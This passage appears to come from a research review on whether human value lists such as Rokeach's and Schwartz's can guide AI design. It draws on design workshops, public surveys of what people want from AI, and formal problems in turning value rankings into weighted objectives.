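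Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, compared children from the same school programme with 24 middle-school and 15 high-school students. All of them could set how confident and how transparent their chatbots would sound, on a scale from 1 to 3. On average, the two younger groups chose more confidence (2.68 and 2.62) than the high-school students (2.29), and the high-school students chose more transparency (2.59) than the younger groups (2.18 and 2.28). The groups took different courses, some in person and some online, so age may not explain these differences. The platform also secretly inserted errors when a student's instructions were vague, which may have affected the settings students chose.

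Ten of the 34 hobby chatbots that the middle-school students made gave wrong or nonsensical answers on purpose. One student who made such a bot still called it fairly trustworthy because it did what it was meant to do. The Maryland coding counted reliability as responsibility, so a bot that reliably gives wrong answers would count as responsible. The student's comment makes sense for a joke bot, but a developer who read only that children want "trustworthy" chatbots would be unlikely to guess that the word could include this one.

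The students also wanted chatbots to behave differently for different purposes. Among the 23 who had built both a hobby chatbot and one for schoolwork, average transparency was 2.20 for the hobby chatbots and 2.52 for the schoolwork ones. One of these students set confidence very high for a chatbot that was supposed to be wrong, and medium for the schoolwork one so that it would accept corrections.

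## Value lists in technology design with adults

Adults, like the students with their hobby and schoolwork chatbots, probably want different things from different machines. Designers have argued for years about whether to start from a general list of values or from the setting where people will use a technology. Rokeach's list plays only a small part in that argument because few computing researchers have tried it with adults.

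### Rokeach's survey in computing research

Of the five computing papers that Dwivedi and colleagues counted, two are about people who build technology. In *Value orientation of computer science students* (1978), Anderson compared value ratings from 313 University of Minnesota students in 1972 and found that computer science majors had a more complex value structure than social science majors. Munson and Posner's *The values of engineers and managing engineers* (1979) is about people already working in the field.

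Both papers are relevant to design, even though neither is about what a machine should do. Engineers whose values differ from other people's can't safely rely on their own sense of what matters. However, the students could rate only the values they were given, so a study like Anderson's can show differences between groups but can't reveal a value the researcher hadn't thought of.

Voida and Mynatt (2005), in *Conveying user values between families and designers*, came closer to design. Halloran (2009), in *The value of values*, places them among researchers who elicit users' values to inform a design, sometimes with the help of an existing list. Pommeranz, Detweiler and colleagues (2011), in *Elicitation of situated values*, report that the families expressed their values in ways that included logic, language, relationships with others and the body. A ranking of 36 words would not show this.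 A researcher has to notice that a family shows its closeness by always eating together before labelling the habit "family security" or "loving".

*One size does not fit all* (He, Greenberg and Huang, 2010) is about devices that show people how much energy they use. Its framework follows the stages people go through when they change a habit, from not considering the change to keeping it up. For each stage, it gives a motivational goal and recommends what the device should do. The framework is based on published research on motivation, including Rokeach's 1973 book, and not on households' own rankings. Dwivedi and colleagues describe this as using the survey as an analytical tool. Used this way, Rokeach's values can help explain why someone might respond to a message about energy, but they don't show which values a particular household holds.

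The fifth paper, *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values* (2018), by Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues, is the closest to AI because it proposes that software use its users' values to resolve conflicts between norms. Overall, these papers provide little evidence that Rokeach's list has helped designers find something they would otherwise have missed about what adults care about. Dwivedi and colleagues cite only one project for using the survey to prompt new designs, Elsayed-Ali's, and it was with children.

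### The dispute in value sensitive design

Much of the argument about value lists has taken place within value sensitive design, an approach that researchers developed in the 1990s to account for human values throughout the design of a technology. *About VSD*, a page on the approach's website, describes three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat and combine. In conceptual work, they identify the values at stake and the people affected, including those who never use the technology. In empirical work, they study those people, and in technical work, they examine how features of the technology support or hinder the values.

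Even a technical setting can depend on values. Pommeranz and colleagues give the example of software that looks for diseased cells in medical images. Its designers have to choose a threshold for flagging disease. A low threshold produces more false alarms, and a high one misses more disease. Designers with different values would choose different thresholds, and they usually choose without asking the patients.

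Value sensitive design defines a value broadly, as whatever a person or group considers important in life, but its researchers have also published lists of values that technology often affects. An early paper, *Value Sensitive Design*, mentions privacy, ownership, physical welfare, freedom from bias, universal usability, autonomy, informed consent and trust. The choice of list affects what a designer will look for, since this one would prompt them to think about consent and Rokeach's would prompt them to think about friendship.

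The best reason to start from a list is that people don't mention everything that matters to them. They may take a value for granted until a product violates it, or be unable to imagine how a new product will affect them. Study participants may also have no reason to speak for people outside the study. A couple choosing a home camera might talk about burglars and never mention the cleaner it would record all day. A designer with "informed consent" on a list has a reason to ask about the cleaner, even if the couple are happy with the camera.

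Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche objected in *Values as Lived Experience* (2009) that designers who start from values they chose themselves will build systems that fit those values rather than the ones that matter to the people concerned. The risk is greatest when researchers settle their definitions in conceptual work before doing any empirical work, because they may then miss anything that doesn't fit. The three wanted designers to discover local values empirically, and did so themselves by interviewing people about photographs.

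Pommeranz and colleagues describe a system for detecting falls in nursing homes that one of them worked on. The designers had identified privacy as a value, so they replaced camera images with a virtual model of the room, which carers and relatives could watch. They overlooked the moral burden on relatives, who could now check on an elderly person at any hour and might feel obliged to. The residents might also have been willing to give up some privacy for safety. Ranking privacy first on a list of values would not have revealed either problem.

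Defenders of lists can reply that value sensitive design already includes empirical work, and that a list is only a reminder. Researchers in the field have studied particular settings, such as public places with webcams and the security of implanted heart devices. Defenders can also point out that local values are sometimes bad. If everyone in a household agrees to record the cleaner in secret, a designer needs a standard from outside the household to object.

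This doesn't fully answer Le Dantec and colleagues, since a reminder can still influence which questions a researcher asks. In *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design* (2012), Borning, who had helped to develop the approach, and Muller suggested a compromise. They wanted the field to soften its claims about universal values and explain the context in which each list was made. They also wanted publications to give participants more of a voice and make it clearer when researchers were speaking for themselves. As in design sessions with children, a developer could wait to show a list until people have talked about the product, then record which values came up only after they saw it.

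### A questionnaire and a week of photographs

Pommeranz and colleagues tested how much a general questionnaire captures compared with people's accounts of their own lives. They used Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, not Rokeach's survey. Six people in different jobs spent a week taking at least ten photographs of things important to them, at work and in their free time. They uploaded the photographs and tagged them in their own words. They filled in the questionnaire the day before an interview in which they explained why they had taken each picture.

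The researchers then matched the tags and interviews to Schwartz's ten values. Most of the values that a person scored highly on the questionnaire also appeared in their photographs and interview, but there were differences in all six cases. A senior manager talked about results, recognition and pride, which belong to achievement, but achievement was not among the values he scored highly. A man who had recently started a business gave power one of his highest scores, but it didn't come up in his tags or interview. He had turned down two contracts because they didn't fit his philosophy, which suggests that he cared more about self-direction.

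Flaws in the questionnaire may not explain every mismatch. Four people scored fairly high on universalism, but only one hinted at it when discussing the photographs. People can care about equality or nature and have nothing related to photograph in an ordinary week. The matching also depended on the researchers' judgement, for example when they counted "work-life balance" as self-direction.

The photographs were most useful for showing what a value meant to someone. One participant associated freedom with flexible hours and working from home, and another with finally having a flat without roommates. The senior manager had photographed a traffic jam to illustrate relaxation, because sitting alone in the car with music was a rest from a busy job. A navigation system given only "relaxation" as his value would probably route him around the traffic.

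However, neither method revealed much about how people trade one value against another. One participant mentioned giving up a short commute for a more enjoyable job, but few others described such a choice. Four of the six also found the questionnaire difficult, and several struggled to find a value word for their own pictures. In *Self-Reflection on Personal Values to support Value-Sensitive Design*, a shorter paper on five of the participants, Pommeranz, Detweiler and colleagues suggest a phone application that would ask people to reflect at the moment something affects a value. That might capture more trade-offs.

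### Workshops for a lung disease application

In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried to translate values into the behaviour of one AI system. The system, Aerial, is an application for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease in which symptoms sometimes suddenly get worse. Aerial estimates the risk of such a flare-up from a 12-item questionnaire and measurements of blood oxygen, lung function and temperature, then gives advice ranging from breathing techniques to contacting a professional immediately. Sending patients to the doctor too readily adds to the pressure on the health service, but patients may suffer if Aerial waits too long.

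The researchers objected that existing questionnaires rank a fixed set of values and reveal little about people's reasons. They cited Liscio's 2024 dissertation on inferring values for a specific context, which makes the same criticism of many ranking methods. They therefore began with the problems of COPD care. In a focus group, a general practitioner, a GP's assistant, a pharmacist and two patients described their experiences, and the researchers turned these into three short stories about dilemmas that the application might cause.

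Three colleagues from the institute then discussed the stories in a two-hour pilot workshop. They first wrote down their thoughts alone, so that the most talkative person wouldn't set the agenda. The facilitator asked what the application should do in each story and why, rather than which values mattered. One participant said that "a COPD patient shouldn't be sent to the doctor for every cough". They disagreed about smokers. One thought that people had a right to keep their smoking private and that the application shouldn't treat smokers differently. Another replied that an application that ignored smoking would relieve symptoms without addressing the cause.

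The researchers identified ten values from the discussion, including patient autonomy, patient well-being, privacy, fairness and pressure on healthcare. The participants found it hard to name values themselves and mostly gave examples. The facilitator translated these into value words and checked them with the participants where possible, and the researchers categorised the rest later. The participants also had a list of common healthcare values, which they said sometimes helped. These findings support both sides of the dispute about lists, because people could discuss the dilemmas without naming a value, but the list sometimes made it easier to say what they meant.

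For the next stage, the researchers kept three of the ten values: autonomy, well-being and pressure on healthcare. They used the literature to break each one down into factors that somebody could measure, such as pain, stress and social support, and considered how these affect each other. For instance, pain can disturb sleep, and social support contributes to both autonomy and well-being. A pharmacist, a children's nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who also has COPD then used a board and coloured chips to decide what the application should recommend:

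1. Each person picked the factors that mattered most for a recommendation, adding any that were missing, and the group agreed on three.
2. The group placed the three factors on the board in order of importance, with larger gaps for larger differences.
3. For each factor, they went through a scale of five levels and put a chip on every level: green for care at home without medication, yellow for medication at home, and red for contacting a professional that day.
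4. They considered whether a combination of factors should change the advice.
5. They looked for exceptions, such as a pandemic.

The group's main factors were shortness of breath, lifestyle and whether patients follow their treatment, though the paper later says the group left out lifestyle because it overlapped with following treatment. When the factors pointed to different advice, the participants wanted the most cautious advice to apply. They also agreed that staff shortages should not limit the care a patient gets.

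### What the participants added

The researchers' cards included pain but not shortness of breath. Participants who knew the disease added shortness of breath within one session, because it is a frequent symptom of COPD, whereas pain is usually less relevant. Rokeach's original list would not have helped, since it doesn't include health. The researchers' preparation was still useful, as participants thought the literature had produced a wider range of factors than they would have come up with.

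The group also decided at what level the advice should change, which a ranking can't show. If a patient ranks "independent" above "responsible", that doesn't determine how breathless the patient should be before the application recommends a doctor. In an earlier pilot, participants thought that moderate pain usually called for medication, but that a patient who wasn't taking the medication should see a doctor, who could explain why it mattered and find out what was stopping them. This gives a developer a rule and a reason for it, and the reason helps with cases the rule doesn't cover.

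Because the group preferred the most cautious advice, the order of importance no longer affects the advice, a consequence that Ziegfeld and colleagues don't discuss. If the chips are numbered from 1 for green to 3 for red, the application takes the highest number, so a factor at the bottom of the board can send a patient to the doctor as easily as one at the top. The ranking helps to choose the factors, but after that the thresholds alone determine the advice.

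Under the same rule, adding a factor can make the advice more cautious but never less. If each factor independently triggers a recommendation to see a doctor on one day in ten, the application would recommend a doctor on 27% of days with three factors and 47% with six. It could easily end up sending people to the doctor for every cough, which someone in the first workshop wanted to avoid. A developer would need to show participants these totals before treating their rule as final, because a rule that seems prudent for one patient can overwhelm a clinic when it is applied to many.

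Some of the group's decisions also depended on assumptions about COPD. Participants considered shortages less relevant partly because shortages are uncommon in COPD care. One participant said the situation would be entirely different for cancer, where medicines run short more often. A developer who recorded only "ignore shortages" might apply that rule in a cancer application, where the same people could well reject it.

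The workshops demonstrate a method, and the researchers present the results as illustrations. Each workshop had three participants, and those in the first were the researchers' colleagues. Nobody put the thresholds into the application or gave the same people a general value survey for comparison, so it is unknown whether patients would be better off with the resulting advice. The researchers also haven't settled how to turn the discussions into a mathematical model, or what to do if patients and insurers want different things. Care at home might feel like independence to a patient at first and like neglect after a few months, and a threshold set in a single afternoon doesn't allow for such changes.

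## Surveys of what adults want from AI systems

AI developers can use Rokeach's survey as a guide only if people's priorities for their own lives indicate what they want from AI. The simplest way to test this is to ask the same people about both and check whether their answers correlate, but very few researchers have. Most have asked only about AI, using a list of values, an open question or a choice between a chatbot's answers. The results depend a good deal on the method, and much of what people ask for isn't on Rokeach's list.

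### Personal values beside judgements about AI

In a master's thesis at Middle East Technical University in Turkey, *Evaluating the Impact of Human Values on Responsible AI Development*, İlhan (2025) surveyed 83 AI practitioners about their personal values, in terms of Schwartz's theory, and their ethical values for AI. İlhan found no significant relationship between the two. The practitioners' age, gender, education and place of work may have slightly affected their ethical decisions. The context also affected which ethical values they put first.

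Personal values may still matter despite this result. With 83 people, a researcher has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .30, but would miss a correlation of .20 more often than not. Practitioners' decisions about AI may also depend more on their employers' rules than on their own values, so the link could be stronger among the general public. Still, a developer could infer someone's wishes for AI from their ranking of Rokeach's values only if the relationship were strong, and a strong relationship would probably have shown up even in this small sample.

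*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) also measured personal values, but compared them with the values an AI inferred from a month of each person's chats. This comparison tests how well a system can infer its user's values rather than what the user wants from it.

### Schwartz's values applied to a machine

Researchers can also keep the items of a personal values survey but ask about AI instead of the respondent. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *ValueCompass*, asked 112 people in seven countries whether AI assistants should align with each of Schwartz's 56 values. Each participant read about an AI system that helped with writing, education, public finance or healthcare, then rated every value from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) or marked it as irrelevant. Since Schwartz took many of his items from Rokeach, the study comes close to testing Rokeach's own items on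 AI.

Many participants thought values such as "ambitious", "healthy", "devout" and "an exciting life" were irrelevant. A typical explanation was that "AI is robots". The form explained "healthy" as "not be sick physically or mentally", and a computer can't be sick. This is probably why participants considered the value irrelevant even though one of the four scenarios was about healthcare, where people presumably want a medical assistant to care about the patient's health.

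Shen and colleagues reworded some items to refer to the user, such as protecting the "human's nation" from enemies, but left others much as they would be for a person, such as believing in "one's own worth". Participants therefore had to guess whether an item meant that the AI should have a quality itself or help people attain it. A public survey that used Rokeach's terminal values in this way would have the same problem.

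In response to an open question, 28 of the 112 participants wrote that AI should remain subordinate to humans, and 27 mentioned fairness or bias. The same team had surveyed 72 people with a list of 49 values for an earlier version, *A Framework of Fundamental Values for Human-AI Alignment* (2024). Those participants largely disagreed that AI should choose its own goals, and most often agreed that it should be prudent, truthful and honest.

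Choosing one's own goals is probably the clearest example of something people want for themselves but not for a machine, since most people would object if somebody else chose their goals. However, Shen and colleagues didn't ask participants about their own lives, so they can't show that the same people held both views. They mainly wanted to compare people's answers with those of language models. Only four people in each country responded to each scenario, which is too few to compare countries.

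### Different standards for people and machines

People may expect different conduct from a human and a machine even if they want both to have the same value. For example, someone could rank "responsible" first among the instrumental values for both and still hold them to different standards. In *Sacrifice one for the good of many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) described a dilemma in which either a person or a robot could save several miners by sacrificing one. People expected the robot to make the sacrifice more than they expected the human to, and blamed the robot more than the human for not making it.

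According to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), people judge a machine more as they judge humans when they think it has more agency, roughly the ability to plan and act. Thinking it has more experience, meaning the capacity to feel, didn't have this effect. If that is right, the difference between the two kinds of judgement may shrink as AI systems do more work by themselves, and results from 2015 may already be out of date.

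People judge wrongdoing by an AI system more harshly than wrongdoing by a human in some ways and less harshly in others. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), participants judged a chatbot or a human assistant that had done something immoral or morally neutral. The immoral act made both seem more capable of wrongdoing, and the effect was larger for the chatbot. But it also made both seem less capable of good and less deserving of moral concern, and there the effect was larger for the human, perhaps because people had rated the chatbot lower on both to begin with.

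There is also evidence that people's ethical standards for humans and robots can be similar. Jorgenson, Willems and colleagues (2024), in *Humans and robots are nearly ethically equivalent*, examined the common assumption that designers of social care robots can model a robot's ethics on what people consider ethical in a human, and found it close to the truth. So a developer can't assume that people's standards for each other do or don't apply to a machine without asking about that machine and its task.

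### A list of values made for AI

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) adapted the Schwartz Value Survey. It kept the basic format, in which respondents see a set of values with explanations and report how important each one is, but replaced all the content with 12 different values: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability, privacy, human autonomy, performance, social good, sustainability, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity.

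The researchers had to change the list because they wanted to know whether the public shared the priorities in published AI ethics guidelines, and inventories of human values lack items for most of those priorities. They took "performance" from AI research, where people often use it to decide which system to release.

In four pilot studies with 40 to 160 people each, participants didn't understand the guidelines' terms "non-maleficence" and "beneficence" well, so the researchers replaced them with "safety" and "social good". They dropped "trust" because it was too general and overlapped with other values. They wrote "human autonomy" in full because people might otherwise think of autonomous cars and robots. Unlike in a survey about one's own life, independence in a survey about AI could be the user's or the machine's, and more of one may mean less of the other.

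Jakesch and colleagues recruited a representative US sample of 743 people, along with 755 crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners. After they removed everyone who had failed more than one attention check, 516, 607 and 140 remained, respectively. The representative sample lost almost a third of its members, which may have made it less representative. Most of the practitioners came through an open call on Twitter.

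Respondents first picked the five values they considered most important for AI in general. In the representative sample, 76% picked safety, compared with the 42% expected if people had chosen at random. More than 60% picked performance, privacy and accountability. The crowdworkers' choices were similar, although fewer of them picked accountability. Practitioners were more likely to pick fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity, and less likely to pick safety and performance.

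The respondents then rated seven of the values for particular systems that predict disease at a clinic, screen loan applications at a bank, choose advertisements or recommend films. Practitioners gave lower ratings on average, especially to privacy, safety and performance. This doesn't necessarily mean they cared less about ethics, since people use rating scales differently. When respondents had to choose between fairness and performance, practitioners were more likely than the representative sample to choose fairness.

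Jakesch and colleagues estimate that political leaning accounts for about 27% of the practitioners' different view of fairness. Among the practitioners, 52% called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the representative sample, and liberals in general gave fairness more priority. Political leaning is related to personal values, so this is indirect evidence that people's general outlook affects what they want from AI. People who reported experiencing discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness above performance, but they more often put it above privacy.

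But these characteristics don't predict much about an individual. The statistical models included respondents' group, gender, ethnicity, age, education, politics and experience, as well as the type of system. Together, these explained only about 6% to 14% of the variation in the importance ratings and 2% to 7% in the choices between values.

The type of system often made more difference than the type of respondent. Changing the system from the bank to the film service lowered the rating of fairness about three times as much as being a practitioner did. Most people put performance above fairness for the clinic and the film service, but did the reverse for the bank and the advertisements. A single ranking of the two values would therefore go against the majority for two of the four systems.

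Other choices were more consistent, with most people in all three groups putting safety above autonomy and transparency, and privacy above performance. However, people were told only that protecting privacy "may make the system's predictions less accurate", not by how much. Someone who would accept a slightly worse film recommendation to protect their data might not accept a missed cancer. The explanation of safety also included performing "reliably", so some people who picked safety may mainly have wanted a system that works.

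Jakesch and colleagues didn't study how respondents understood the values or which other values they would have added. They warn that a majority's preference doesn't establish what developers ought to do.

Later interviews suggest that practitioners may not think in terms of lists of values. In *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) gave 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents three manufacturing dilemmas designed to bring the same 12 values into conflict. Most participants rarely referred to these values. Some based their arguments on the law, business interests and the customer's right to decide, and others on technical safeguards and human review. A smaller number made explicitly moral arguments.

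One software engineer asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" The question expresses a view about who is responsible for what a tool does, which ranking fairness or safety wouldn't reveal. Eleven people are too few to show how common each way of thinking is, but their views are a reason to ask practitioners for arguments as well as priorities.

### 1,500 answers in people's own words

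The largest body of evidence from people who weren't given a list to choose from is PRISM, a dataset published in 2024. It contains survey answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers across 75 countries, who also chatted with language models. One question asked them to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave. They wrote two to five sentences describing the traits it should always have and anything they didn't want to see.

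Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, classified these answers. Truthfulness was the most requested value, with 49% of people asking for it, while fewer than a quarter asked for each of the others. The answers averaged about 40 words, so they show what came to mind first. People may well have wanted things they didn't think to mention, especially if chatbots already did them.

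In PRISM, only 2% of people asked for privacy, while more than 60% of Jakesch and colleagues' representative sample put it among their five most important values. The two studies covered different systems, and people probably worry more about privacy when a bank handles their data than when they write instructions for a chatbot. But seeing "privacy" on a list must also have reminded some people that they cared about it.

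The share of people who want AI to be obedient also differs between surveys. About 5% of people in PRISM asked for obedience, whereas a quarter of the ValueCompass participants wrote that AI should remain subordinate. The ValueCompass participants had just rated 56 values, including "obedient" and "authority", which may have prompted that answer. A developer could reach very different conclusions about how much people want to be in control, depending on which figure they took as the public's view.

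### Different demands behind the same word

Most people who wanted truthfulness just used words like "factual" or "accurate". Those who went into more detail had different ideas about how an AI system should arrive at the truth. Some wanted it to present all sides and let users make up their own minds. Others wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group mentioned science, peer review or fact-checking. Some asked for knowledge even if it was unpopular, or rejected "political correctness".

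These demands often lead to the same answer, but they can lead to different ones on the subjects where people most want the truth. One PRISM participant wanted to know whether COVID vaccines were safe, received accurate answers and dismissed them as propaganda. Someone who wanted the expert consensus would have found them satisfactory. A developer who recorded both people as wanting "truthful" AI would still have to decide whose idea of truth to follow.

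People also didn't always choose what they asked for. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations and found factual claims in 12 of them, nine of which contained at least one error. In two, the user preferred the answer with the most mistakes. The models were from 2024 or earlier, so the error rate is weak evidence about current ones. But any developer who trains a reward model on people's choices still faces this problem, because someone can want accurate answers and be unable to recognise them.

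People disagreed on some other questions. Of the about 15% who mentioned whether AI should behave like a human, 57% were in favour, 33% were against and 10% had mixed feelings. One person wanted "a false compassion" even though AI has no feelings, and another found human-like AI "very creepy". People also disagreed about guardrails, which are rules about what a model may discuss or produce. Of the 11% who mentioned them, 65% wanted them and 23% didn't. Averaging such answers could produce a moderately friendly and moderately strict assistant that suits neither side.

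Many people attached conditions to what they wanted, such as that a model should avoid abusive language unless a user expressly requested it, or behave differently in professional work and storytelling. The survey question had suggested the contrast between work and storytelling, so PRISM can't show how often people would think of it themselves. The conditions are still useful to developers, because "polite by default, rude on request" describes a system's behaviour much better than the rank of "polite" does.

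Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also looked for differences between groups. Men were about 12 percentage points less likely to ask for a kind and supportive system, and people with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. They call this analysis exploratory. It covers demographics but not personal values, so it doesn't show whether, for instance, people who value kindness in their own lives want a kinder chatbot.

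### How the requests compare with Rokeach's values

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale considered several existing schemes for classifying the answers and chose the ValueCompass list, which covered more of what people had written than the others. It still didn't fit well enough, so they added categories for behaving like a human and for seeking a relationship with the user, and changed three existing ones. "Social order", for example, became a category for guardrails.

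A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers and agreed only moderately with the first coder (average kappa .49). They disagreed particularly about kindness and support, the second most common category, which makes its 23% share less certain. Agreement between the first coder and a language model was slightly higher (.55), but that coder had seen the model's results before finishing the main coding.

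The table compares Rokeach's 36 values with the ten most requested categories, the most disliked one and two disputed ones. The matches are judgements made for this reference, based on the codebook's definitions and Rokeach's short explanations.

| What people asked for | Share | Closest Rokeach value | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness: accurate, verifiable facts | 49% | honest | partial |
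| Kindness and support | 23% | helpful, loving | direct |
| Utility: solving people's problems | 22% | capable, helpful | partial |
| Politeness | 22% | polite | direct |
| Keeping people from danger | 21% | family security, national security | partial |
| Being easy to understand | 19% | none | none |
| Prudence: critical, evidence-based judgement | 18% | logical, intellectual | partial |
| No bias or attempt to influence users | 18% | freedom | partial |
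| Customisation | 12% | none | none |
| Equality and social justice | 12% | equality | direct |
| Understanding different perspectives | 10% | broadminded | direct |
| Behaving like a human | 9% | none | none |
| Guardrails | 7% | obedient, self-controlled | partial |

Only four of the 13 categories directly match a Rokeach value, and accuracy, the most common category, isn't one of them. Rokeach explained "honest" as "sincere, truthful", but someone who repeats a false rumour in good faith is honest without being accurate. The codebook had a separate category for honesty, which only 9% of people requested. A developer who used Rokeach's word for both categories might instruct a chatbot to be sincere when people wanted it to be accurate.

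The partial match for danger could also mislead. The fifth of people in this category mostly wanted AI not to harm users, help terrorists or spread misinformation. The codebook's label combines national and family security, so someone who read only the label might think these people wanted AI to defend their country.

The direct matches aren't strong evidence for Rokeach's list, because the codebook builds on Schwartz's list, which built on Rokeach's. The mismatches are more informative. Five of the eight most requested categories (truthfulness, utility, being easy to understand, prudence and customisation) belong to parts of the codebook outside Schwartz's ten types. Shen and colleagues had extended Schwartz's list after reviewing research on AI, because it didn't cover everything relevant to machines.

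Rokeach's list also can't record that people reject something. In PRISM, 265 people didn't want AI to take sides or influence users and only 12 did, which a ranking of positive values wouldn't show as clearly.

Nobody asked for Rokeach's values of forgiveness, inner harmony, self-respect, social recognition or a world of beauty. The question was about how the model should behave, so people may still want AI to help them find inner harmony. Rokeach's terminal values might come up more often in a survey about what AI should be for.

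The result for capability depends heavily on how the category is defined. Only six of the 1,500 people received the code for being capable, ambitious or intelligent, whereas the Maryland researchers found capability in all ten of the children's machines. Adults surely want competent AI too, but the PRISM codebook defined this category partly as receiving admiration for one's abilities, and put solving people's problems under "utility".

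### Choosing between answers

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries without requiring them to use value words. Participants ranked four possible replies to each of up to 20 prompts, on subjects where the best behaviour is open to debate, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave.

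People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The participants never read the Model Spec, so the 80% agreement doesn't mean that they endorsed it. The ranking model might have agreed with them partly because its earlier training included data on human preferences. The participants could also rank only the replies that OpenAI gave them.

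OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the document, then adopted some, postponed some and rejected others. One difficulty was that participants judged each reply separately, without considering its wider effects. For instance, someone might reasonably approve of erotica for an adult user without thinking about how to keep it from children, so a better measure of individual preferences would not be enough to decide such cases.

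In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) returned to the same participants' reasons. For each prompt, people had rated six suggested criteria for a good reply on a scale from −10 to 10, and they could add their own. A negative rating meant the model should avoid something, and a rating further from zero meant the person cared more. These ratings recorded opposition and strength of feeling, which Rokeach's ranks leave out. After cleaning the data, the researchers had around 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

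The criteria often conflicted. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some people wanted no moral or religious commentary, while others wanted the reply to explain the Islamic context. Someone who ranks "broadminded" first among the values in their own life could have asked for either.

Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria by scoring new replies and having 982 people rank them. When two replies had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As with Rokeach's survey, the results were better for the group, and the scores correctly predicted the order of about 75% of pairs in the group's average ranking. The replies were all versions of one popular answer, so people may have found them hard to tell apart.

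The researchers also made a shorter set with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The criteria for this prompt were to warn about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the benefits of having women in leadership, and not encourage advertisements for men only. A developer can check a reply against these far more easily than against "equality" or "helpful". But they were written for one question, so someone would still have to work out what they imply for a manager who asks how to avoid hiring people over 50.

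## Formal and philosophical analysis of turning value rankings into objectives

Each criterion in CoVal applies to a single prompt, but a developer needs an objective that also covers requests nobody anticipated. A short, general ranking of values could apply to every request, but the developer must make several more decisions to turn it into an objective, and the ranking doesn't settle most of them.

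### The proposal to use value frameworks in objectives

Dwivedi and colleagues hope that their study will inspire research into how AI practitioners can use frameworks such as Rokeach's "in their optimization objectives", but they don't describe a procedure. They think machine learning researchers who label human values have mostly borrowed moral categories, such as duties, and neglected "material values". They cite Han, Kelly and colleagues (2022), whose *Aligning artificial intelligence with human values* approaches the problem through phenomenology, the philosophical study of how people experience the world.

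In this tradition, a "material" value is one with its own content, such as beauty or courage, and the term does not refer to possessions. Kant's rule that one should act only on principles everyone could follow is, by contrast, purely formal. Han and colleagues conclude that designers can define a finite set of human values and adapt it to the stable tasks in life that AI systems will perform. Dwivedi and colleagues add that established frameworks like Rokeach's put such values into practice.

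Rokeach's list doesn't fit entirely on one side of this contrast, since it includes honesty and forgiveness, which he called moral values. The larger difficulty is that a list of values, even a ranked one, isn't yet a way of choosing between actions.

The formal model in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows what a system needs besides a ranking of values. It starts with the options an agent can choose between, such as possible answers to a question. For each value, a function scores how well each answer fits that value, which specifies what the value means in that situation. The agent's value system then ranks the answers by combining their scores according to how important each value is to the agent. Rokeach's survey ranks only the value words and provides none of the scores.

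*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) describes three tasks in inferring people's values: identifying the relevant values, estimating each person's value system, and aggregating the systems of different people. Rokeach's survey replaces the first task with a fixed list and does part of the second through ranking, but the aggregation still has to be done.

### How much more one value matters than another

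Suppose someone asks an assistant whether their business plan will work. Answer A states every doubt in full but gives no useful advice. Answer B plays down one of the doubts and explains how to improve the plan. A developer scores both answers from 0 to 1 on honesty and helpfulness, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each answer.

| Answer | Honesty | Helpfulness | Total with weights .51 and .49 | Total with weights .99 and .01 |
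|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | .608 | .992 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | .849 | .801 |

Both pairs of weights put honesty first, but the first pair favours B and the second favours A. The better answer changes from B to A when the weight on honesty rises above about .78. Compared with A, B gives up 0.2 of honesty and gains 0.7 of helpfulness, so B is better unless a unit of honesty is worth more than 3.5 units of helpfulness. A person who ranks "honest" above "helpful" has said only that a unit of honesty is worth more than one unit of helpfulness.

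A ranking of all 18 values on one of Rokeach's lists leaves their weights even more open. The top-ranked value could have barely more than an eighteenth of the total weight or nearly all of it.

Developers could use a formula to turn ranks into weights, but the choice of formula can decide the outcome. Suppose a person ranks "honest" first and "helpful" fifth. AI system A is more honest than system B, B's lead in helpfulness is twice as large as A's lead in honesty, and the two are equal on the other 16 values. One formula gives 18 points to the first value, 17 to the second and so on. This makes honesty worth about 1.3 times as much as helpfulness, so B scores higher. Another formula gives each value 1 divided by its rank. This makes honesty worth five times as much as helpfulness, so A scores higher. Both formulas keep the person's order, and nothing in the survey favours one over the other.

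A developer can avoid assigning weights by giving the first value absolute priority and using the second only to break ties. This makes the ranking a complete rule, but an extreme one. If honesty ranked first, an answer that scored .81 on honesty would beat one that scored .80, even if the higher-scoring answer was useless and the other solved the person's problem. With finely graded scores, exact ties would be rare, so the lower-ranked values would hardly ever matter.

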